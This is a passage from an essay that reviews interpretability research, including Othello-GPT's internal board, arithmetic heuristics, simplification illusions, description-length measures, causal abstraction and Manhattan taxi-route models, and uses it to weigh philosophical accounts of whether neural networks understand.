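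The network started with only a few internal states. As it learned, it developed a separate state for each of the 2,047 training strings, counting the empty string. Once it had fitted the data, states began to merge. All 103,460 pairs of strings that came to share a state required the same answers whatever digits were added to both. Eventually the network had a fixed set of states, and each further digit moved it from one to another, so the length of the string no longer mattered.

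This is one of the best examples of a network that transfers because it has compressed something. It compresses by merging states, which is also why it can handle strings a thousand times longer than any it was trained on. But a two-state machine can do this task, unlike most real tasks.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is much more complicated. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as C4. The network never received the rules or a depiction of the board.

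On new games, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. A copy trained on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, chose an illegal move 0.02 per cent of the time on games it couldn't have seen. This is modest transfer, since different openings can lead to the same position.

Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error of about 2 per cent in the best layers, or roughly one wrong square per board. The same kind of probe had an error of about 25 per cent on an untrained network, so its accuracy depended partly on what the trained network had learned. Linear probes had errors above 20 per cent even on the trained network.

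The linear probes had been trained to identify each disc as black or white. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and a linear probe can easily read the board in those terms. A disc labelled "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, so to recover its colour a probe has to combine the label with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do.

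To find out whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited its activity partway through a prediction. They adjusted the activity until the probe's output changed for a single disc, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that can't.

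| Edited position | Errors per board, predictions before the edit | Errors per board, predictions after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Impossible in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal board. We wouldn't expect an edit that merely disrupted the network to produce the correct legal moves, and the network can't have memorised continuations for positions that no game can reach. The impossible boards also test whether the part of the network that turns a position into moves generalises out of distribution.

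Othello-GPT's board is also a compressed record. A list of 40 moves, each to one of 60 squares, takes about 236 bits, while a board of 64 squares, each in one of three states, takes at most about 101. The board leaves out the order of the moves, which doesn't affect what is legal next.

The network keeps this record in more than one place, though. When Li and colleagues edited one layer, the next layer sometimes changed the disc back, so they had to repeat the edit in each later layer.

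### Many local rules

Othello-GPT could represent the board compactly without having a compact rule for finding legal moves. A programmer would write one rule and apply it in all eight directions from every square. A network could instead store a separate rule for each pattern of discs that makes a move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns, counting every square, direction and length of line.

Othello-GPT seems to have many local rules of this kind. For example, one neuron becomes active when someone has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's". This rule is sometimes wrong, in which case later layers correct it.

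*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its internal board and then using it to predict legal moves. Either step could still consist of hundreds of local rules. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) concludes that the network has an internal model of the board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

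The interventions don't show whether a network uses one general rule or many local ones. A network with 1,036 separate rules would pass Li and colleagues' test as easily as one with a single general rule, since each local rule would check its own squares on the edited board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned very similar features of the board. That makes it more likely that networks like these represent the board, but it doesn't show how compactly they apply the rules.

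Ordinary language models provide more direct evidence of local rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found the parts that matter by patching, which meant recording a model's activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", inserting one piece of it into the original calculation, and measuring how far the answer moved from 158 towards 38. When they replaced the activity of all the other parts with average activity, the parts they had identified accounted for about 96 per cent of one model's performance.

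In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to get the right answers. Each tended to respond to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. No such neuron can produce the answer alone, but several together can. If a second neuron promoted numbers ending in 8, the two would overlap only at 158, 168 and 178, and a third that promoted results below 165 would leave 158.

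Nikankin and colleagues classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons as rules of thumb like these, and concluded that the models neither memorise sums nor follow a general algorithm. Their case against memorisation is stronger than their case against a general algorithm. They counted a neuron as following a rule if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the cases the rule covers. But a single neuron from the modular-addition network responds to certain bands of numbers, so it would also look like a crude rule of thumb, and one can see the general method only by considering the neurons together. Nikankin and colleagues do discuss earlier evidence of periodic features in language models, which they regard as one part of a more complex mechanism.

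### Simplicity in the description

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and think a network is simple when only their description of it is. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this by training small transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. The transformers had to predict which closing bracket comes next, which requires finding the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched.

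A transformer draws on earlier positions by comparing a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a list for each earlier position, called a key. Friedman and colleagues kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most on training examples, then ran the network with these simplified versions. With four dimensions left, it made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. That result alone would suggest that the network did this part of the task in four dimensions.

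The original network was still almost always right on unfamiliar arrangements, but the simplified one often gave a different answer. An eight-dimensional version also failed at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. The strongest directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. These facts are usually enough for familiar examples, but unfamiliar ones require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation.

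Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained to complete Java programs. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75 per cent in Java, and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

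This is a serious problem for the claim that low dimension explains transfer. A researcher who measures the dimension of a network's activity on familiar data may capture only the part that suffices for that data and miss the part that transfer depends on. The objection is weaker for the ten directions in the modular-addition network, because Nanda and colleagues could check them against every sum the network can receive.

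A simplified version of a network can also do better than the original on new data, so its success doesn't establish that the original would succeed. When Friedman and colleagues forced the network to attend only to the best-matching position, it did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets.

A network's method can also look complex because of how researchers describe it. Networks can learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier researchers thought the method was messier than the one networks use for addition, because it seemed to involve so many frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) explains that they found so many because they used the frequencies suited to addition. The right mathematical tool shows that the network simply converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

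Multiplication modulo 7, for example, becomes addition when each number from 1 to 6 is written as a power of 3. The first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, which is 5 more than 7. Researchers therefore need to consider whether they have looked for a general rule in the right terms before concluding that a network has only a patchwork of rules.

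### The same output from different internals

Two networks can behave identically but differ in how well they are organised inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compare two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the coordinates of one pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also plot each hidden unit's activity across the pixels as a picture, which lets them see how the network builds the skull.

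One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program produced variations on them. The other learned to reproduce the finished skull through gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The first network's hidden units divided the picture into meaningful parts, while the second's were disorganised.

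Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured if the network handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. Ideally, a representation would have one piece for each concept, and the pieces would not interfere with each other.

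Drawing a symmetrical face illustrates the difference. If a network first converts the horizontal coordinate into the distance from the centre line, it needs to draw only one eye, and any change to that eye appears on both sides. Another network could produce the same picture by drawing the two eyes separately, but changing one would leave the other unchanged. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting weights changed the image in much more meaningful ways in the evolved networks.

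The two skull networks agree on every input, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations are equivalent under observation but respond differently to intervention. The difference matters in practice when a network has to learn something more. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a network with separate methods of arithmetic for calculus and for physics would have to learn any improvement in arithmetic twice.

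The evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one image, and the two kinds of network differ in both how they developed and their objectives. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the findings extend to large models. They expect models with fractured representations to perform poorly at the frontier of human knowledge, where there are few examples to learn from. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis counts against a strong version of that prediction, unless Claude's representations of mathematics are less fractured than the hypothesis suggests.

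### Consequences for the rival accounts

If a network has a compact structure but doesn't use it, that structure can't be why the network succeeds, and most accounts of understanding wouldn't count it in the network's favour. Wilkenfeld requires both a representation and a process that unpacks it, and Freeborn requires the system to derive its predictions from its model. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state represents something only if the system uses it because of the information it carries, so an unused state represents nothing. Unused structure is more of a problem for Tamir and Shech's indicators. Two of them describe what a layer contains, so unused structure could make a network appear to understand more than it does unless researchers also intervene.

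Information that a network does not use can become useful later. The image networks that learned new categories best were those that had kept more distinctions within each category than their original task required. Tamir and Shech count quick learning of related tasks as a sign of understanding. Anyone who agrees with them has some reason to value information that a network holds but does not yet use.

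The accounts divide differently when a network uses its internal structure but that structure is fragmented. On Wilkenfeld's definition, a network with a thousand local rules for Othello understands the game less well than one with a single general rule, because its description is longer, but it still understands something. Freeborn calls this fractured understanding. Beckmann and Queloz could say that Othello-GPT understands the state of the board but lacks principled understanding of which moves are legal.

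Fragmentation matters on Hills's account because someone who understands why a move is legal can apply the same reason elsewhere on the board. A network with a separate rule for each part of the board might get every case right without treating any two alike. It makes no difference to Searle's argument whether the rules are fragmented, because a man in a locked room could follow one rule or a thousand without learning that he was playing a game.

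Fragmentation into local rules partly weakens the claim that compactness produces transfer. Othello-GPT predicted legal moves even for boards that no game can reach, and its compact record of the board helps explain how. But if it used local rules to get from that record to the legal moves, it did not need a general rule to make those predictions.

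## How to test a trained network for understanding

The rival accounts disagree about what understanding requires, but researchers can test most of the requirements on a trained network. A thorough test has six steps:

1. Name the property that the network supposedly understands.
2. Decide which changes to the input should alter the answer and which should not.
3. Measure how compact the network's representation is.
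4. Test whether the network still succeeds after the changes chosen in step 2.
5. Intervene on the representation to find out whether the network uses it.
6. Retrain the network without the compact layer, or without whatever pushed it towards a simple solution, and test it again.

The first two steps have to come before anyone sees the results, because someone who already knows where a network fails can always decide that those failures concern a property other than understanding.

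### The property and the changes

The property being tested should be specific. "Understanding Manhattan" could mean representing which turns are legal at each intersection or how to reach a destination, and a network could represent one without the other.

Freeborn gives a formula for the changes that should not matter. Let ω be a situation, π a change to it that leaves the relevant structure alone, and *p̂* the network's prediction. The network passes if

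$$\hat{p}(\omega) \approx \hat{p}(\pi(\omega))$$

for every situation in the intended domain and every change in a chosen family. For a network that recognises animals, the family might include new backgrounds and new lighting. The wider the family a network can withstand, the more it understands on Freeborn's account.

As Freeborn acknowledges, the choice of a family of changes depends on what the researcher is interested in. For example, the background of a photograph is irrelevant to whether it shows a horse but relevant to whether it shows a farm. A network that gives the same answer to every input also satisfies the formula perfectly, so researchers need a second family of changes that should alter the answer, and have to check that the network's answer does change.

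Testing one prediction at a time can miss serious failures. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified game of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if the column has room. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Its failure shows only over a series of moves long enough to fill a column.

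Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their first measure takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The second takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in only one of them. These match the two families of changes. (They call the first measure "sequence compression", but it concerns behaviour, not bits or dimensions, so "same-state score" is a clearer name.)

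### Measures of compactness

Researchers who measure effective dimension have to choose a formula, and the choice can change the result a great deal. Besides the participation ratio, many use the effective rank. This starts from the singular values of the table of activity, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances if each column averages zero. Each singular value is divided by their total to give a share, *s*, and the effective rank is

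$$\exp\left(-\sum_i s_i \ln s_i\right)$$

The example in the first section had two directions with a variance of 45 each and eight with a variance of 1.25 each. Its participation ratio is about 2.5, but its effective rank is about 6.8, because effective rank uses the square roots of the variances, which gives the weak directions more influence. Two measurements of dimensionality are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

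One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to compare each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread along a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. On a surface, it is typically about 1.41 times as far. The method works on curved shapes if the points are close enough together, but noise scatters neighbouring points in all directions, so a noisy line can look high-dimensional. High dimensions are also hard to tell apart, because the ratio is about 1.072 in ten dimensions and 1.065 in eleven.

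Neither measure gives the length of a network's description, but any compressed file that reproduces the network sets an upper limit on it. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, used this idea to follow small transformers as they learned arithmetic modulo 113. When they compressed the weights directly with a standard program, the file size hardly changed during training, because most of the file recorded random detail. So they simplified each network first:

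1. They approximated its tables of weights with fewer components and rounded the numbers.
2. They rejected the simplified version if its error on the training data differed too much from the original's.
3. They compressed the versions that passed, and searched for the settings that gave the smallest file.

This made the files 30 to 40 times smaller than direct compression did. The description length rose while the networks memorised their training examples and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty also memorised, but their descriptions stayed long and they never generalised.

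This is good evidence that a shorter description accompanies generalisation in these networks. But the method gives only an upper limit on the description's length, so it can miss a simple solution. A cruder version that only rounded the weights failed to detect the rise and fall in length in some networks. The measured length also depends on how much extra error the researchers tolerate, although the rise and fall appeared at every tolerance they tried.

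The measure also depends on assumptions about which weights are likely. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) explains this with an example in which one person sends another a model. The length of the message depends on assumptions they agree on beforehand. If they assume Gaussian distributions of fixed width, the message length reduces to the sum of the model's squared weights, so weight decay penalises one kind of description length. DeMoss and colleagues object that small weights can still hold complicated detail in their later digits.

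There is also a theorem that connects description length with success on held-out data. If a network's description has length *K* and it learned from *n* examples, then except with a small probability δ,

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K + 2\log K + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The addition networks learned from about 2,550 examples. The theorem guarantees something only if its last term is less than 1, and with that many examples the whole network would have to fit in less than a kilobyte. None of the networks was small enough. Even a useful guarantee would cover only new examples from the same source, so it would not replace a test of transfer.

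### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction uses interventions to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Researchers write the algorithm as a series of intermediate results, match each result to part of the network's activity, and check whether changing that part has the effect the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task with four items. The answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. A test of it might go like this:

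1. Give the network the items A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".
2. Give it D, E, F, F, and record the activity that supposedly stores whether the first pair matches. Here it doesn't.
3. Run the first input again with the recorded activity inserted. According to the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to "yes".

The researchers repeat this with many inputs and report how often the network gives the predicted answer.

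The right activity to swap is hard to find because an intermediate result may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore train a function, called an alignment map, that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, and then swap the values of some of those coordinates. A linear map can only rotate or reflect the space of activity, while a nonlinear one can bend it in complicated ways.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, almost any network that does a task will fit almost any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that activity in each layer can produce every possible output, and that the algorithm's steps fit in order into the network's layers. Under these conditions, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and select activity that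 leads to the algorithm's answer, so the map performs the computation that researchers would attribute to the network.

In one experiment, language models had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". With a complicated enough map between the models' internal states and the proposed algorithm, the algorithm matched the models perfectly, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

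One remedy is to allow only linear maps. As a model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the linear map's success rose roughly in step with the model's own. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also contribute something of their own. Another remedy is to test the map on unfamiliar cases. The complicated map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training. Researchers should therefore require an interpretation to generalise, as they require the network to. This requirement still doesn't determine how complicated a map may be, which Sutter and colleagues think researchers have to decide case by case.

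*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also requires an explanation to match the network's activity at each layer, not just its outputs.

### Retraining

The first five steps could establish that a network has a compact representation, uses it and transfers, but not that it transfers because the representation is compact. To test that, researchers have to change how compact the representation is and see whether transfer changes too.

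This step is weak because it is hard to change only one thing. When Rajpal and Goodman removed their bottleneck, they also removed the layer that learned gradually. DeMoss and colleagues designed a penalty on the effective rank of the weights, which produced the networks with the lowest rank and the shortest descriptions. But they combined the penalty with weight decay and random noise in the weights, and networks trained with weight decay alone also generalised. Their results show that some pressure towards simplicity was necessary in these experiments, but not that it had to act on the number of dimensions.

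A better experiment would make networks compact by several methods and to several degrees. If transfer improved with compactness with every method, the improvement would be less likely to be a side effect of one of them.

### A network trained on taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues' main experiment in 2024 is a good case for working through these steps, partly because later researchers have reinterpreted it. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks never received the street map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes and another, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 91 million random routes.

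The property in question is which turns are legal at each intersection and where they lead. This should depend on which intersection the taxi is at and not on how it got there.

Both networks did very well by ordinary measures. Almost all their next turns were legal, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection from their last layer more than 90 per cent of the time. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of starting points and destinations 97 per cent of the time. Both networks had much worse same-state scores, at 0.10 for the one trained on shortest routes and 0.50 for the one trained on random routes, where a perfect map would score 1.

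Vafa and colleagues then forced the networks to take detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that kept the destination reachable.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
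| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The first network seems to have failed almost every time it had to leave its route. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. Each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being forced, so about 68 per cent of routes of that length would contain no forced turn, which is very close to the 69 per cent the network completed.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. Even for the network trained on random routes, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, the map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real street map.

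But that conclusion rested on the networks' behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked more closely inside the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map. They averaged the network's activity at each intersection to get a direction for that intersection. They could then use these directions to identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections.

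To find out whether the network used these directions, they placed the taxi one turn from its destination, subtracted the direction for its true position and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 trials. When they used the directions for random intersections instead, the figure was 8 per cent. Sutter and colleagues' objection has little force here, because the test only adds and subtracts averages and so involves no complicated map that could perform the computation in the network's place.

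The network also represented the streets, though less reliably. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn, activation along the direction for the correct next intersection increased most in 76.6 per cent of cases. A separate circular representation encoded which way the destination lay. Without it, the network still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

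Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the network losing track of its position. The 4,516 directions they found overlap, with 90 per cent of their variance in 244 dimensions. In familiar conditions, the direction for the true position is the strongest. It weakens after many turns with the destination still far away, which rarely happened in training, and noise can then make the direction for another intersection stronger. When that happens, the network outputs a turn that is legal at the other intersection but not at the true one.

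They confirmed this explanation by adding the correct position back after every turn. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the same-state score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The original same-state score was also misleading because the network had represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they examined. The 94 pairs that failed the test did so because of errors in the continuations.

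Vafa and colleagues' conclusion still seems right for the network trained on shortest routes. The earlier probe usually recovered the taxi's position from this network too, but Beckmann and colleagues' averaging method reached 90 per cent accuracy at only 12.7 per cent of intersections. Their probe for where each turn leads was right only 23.5 per cent of the time. So the two networks failed for different reasons, which the detour test alone could not have revealed.

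In this case, compactness also contributed to the errors in unfamiliar conditions, because packing thousands of intersections into a few hundred dimensions makes them easier to confuse. The packing has a benefit too, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions, and confusing two of those does no immediate harm.

Retraining experiments give more support to compactness. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained four transformers on the random routes. One learned only to predict the next turn. Two others, trained with multi-token prediction and joint multi-token prediction, also learned to predict later turns. The fourth learned to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next turn, which encourages it to keep everything it needs in a single summary.

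| Training method | Effective rank | Same-state score | Valid routes with 75% forced turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 160.1 | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 57.7 | 0.64 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 215.8 | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next internal state | 52.7 | 0.71 | 95% |

The two networks with a low effective rank handled detours best, as defenders of compactness would predict. But the comparison covers only four networks, and each training method changed both the network's rank and what it learned about the future. The network with the highest rank also did slightly better than the one trained only on the next turn. A stronger test would vary the effective rank while keeping the training method the same.

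Even the plain network did better than Vafa and colleagues' version, which completed 74 per cent of routes in a similar test. Teoh and colleagues trained theirs on the data six times instead of once, so some of the original weakness may have come from too little training.

### Tests of behaviour alone

Researchers can't examine the inside of every system, and some philosophers think they don't need to. Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose five levels of understanding an algorithm, based on what a person or machine can do. They build on Wilkenfeld's 2013 account of understanding as having a representation one can manipulate. Their examples use Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller.

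| Level | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get simple cases right | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2 | Show each step | Do the same for 462 and 948, with working |
| 3 | State the general procedure | Write a program for any two whole numbers |
| 4 | Find examples and explain the method | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 |
| 5 | Reason about changes | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds steps |

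The answer at level 4 is 34, because 34 and 55 are consecutive Fibonacci numbers and each division reduces them as little as possible. The answer at level 5 is no, because Euclid's algorithm takes two divisions for 3 and 2 but only one for 6 and 2.

Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could pass the first three levels. The top two are generally harder to fake, except when the algorithm is famous, because a language model could have memorised explanations from textbooks. Researchers could reduce this problem by inventing an algorithm and asking about that. Reid and Vempala gave their questions to students and to several versions of ChatGPT, which later models have long since surpassed.

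Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues (2024) propose a similar test for science in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. Their benchmark would test whether a person or machine can retrieve relevant information, arrange it into an explanation, and infer how things would differ in other circumstances. It could also test people using a model.

The proposal fits de Regt's own account. As Lawrence and colleagues describe it, scientists understand a theory if they can work out its consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands tides can tell at once that a heavier Moon would make them higher. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt's kind of understanding requires neither subjective awareness nor true beliefs. Someone who accepts this account has less reason to look inside a machine to judge whether it understands.

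These tests are easier to apply than the six steps, and they also cover the ability to explain, which the steps omit. They are less useful for deciding whether compactness produces understanding, because two systems could give the same answers with very different representations. They also can't be applied to networks that don't use language, such as the tide network.

Some behavioural tests, such as the same-state score, don't rely on explanations in language. Vafa and colleagues also applied this score to language models that solved puzzles about seating three people in three seats. When the clues fixed everyone's place, GPT-4 was always right. But given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored only 0.21. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.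 The taxi network is another reason for caution, because a low score may reflect trouble using a good model in unfamiliar conditions.

### Results that would change each view

Most test results would change a philosopher's view of whether a particular network understands, but not the philosopher's definition of understanding. Results could more easily refute the claim that networks transfer because they are compact, since that claim is about cause and effect. If a network transferred equally well after researchers made it no longer compact, the claim would be false of that network.

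The six steps mostly don't test the abilities that Hills's account depends on. The most relevant evidence for that account would come from altering the internal states behind a system's answer and checking whether the system's explanation changes to match, as with the tide network's angles.

No result of these tests could persuade Searle that a network understands. They measure only patterns of activity or behaviour, which he thinks water pipes could reproduce, and not the causal powers he thinks a machine would need to understand.

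| Possible result | Understanding is compression that transfers | Understanding needs a suitable model that the system uses (Freeborn) | Understanding why needs a grasp of reasons (Hills) | Understanding needs a mind (Searle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network is compact but fails when irrelevant details change | Counts against understanding | Counts against understanding | Counts against understanding | No effect |
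| It transfers, but changing the compact structure has no effect on its answers | Refutes the view that this structure explains its success | Counts against understanding, unless it uses another model | Little effect | No effect |
| It transfers equally well after retraining that leaves it much less compact | Refutes the view that it needed compactness to transfer | Little effect, if it still doesn't memorise | No effect | No effect |
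| It passes all six steps | Establishes understanding | Strong evidence that it understands the named property | Partial evidence | No effect |
| Its explanations change correctly with the states behind its answers | Little effect | Further evidence that it uses its model | Strong evidence of understanding | No effect |
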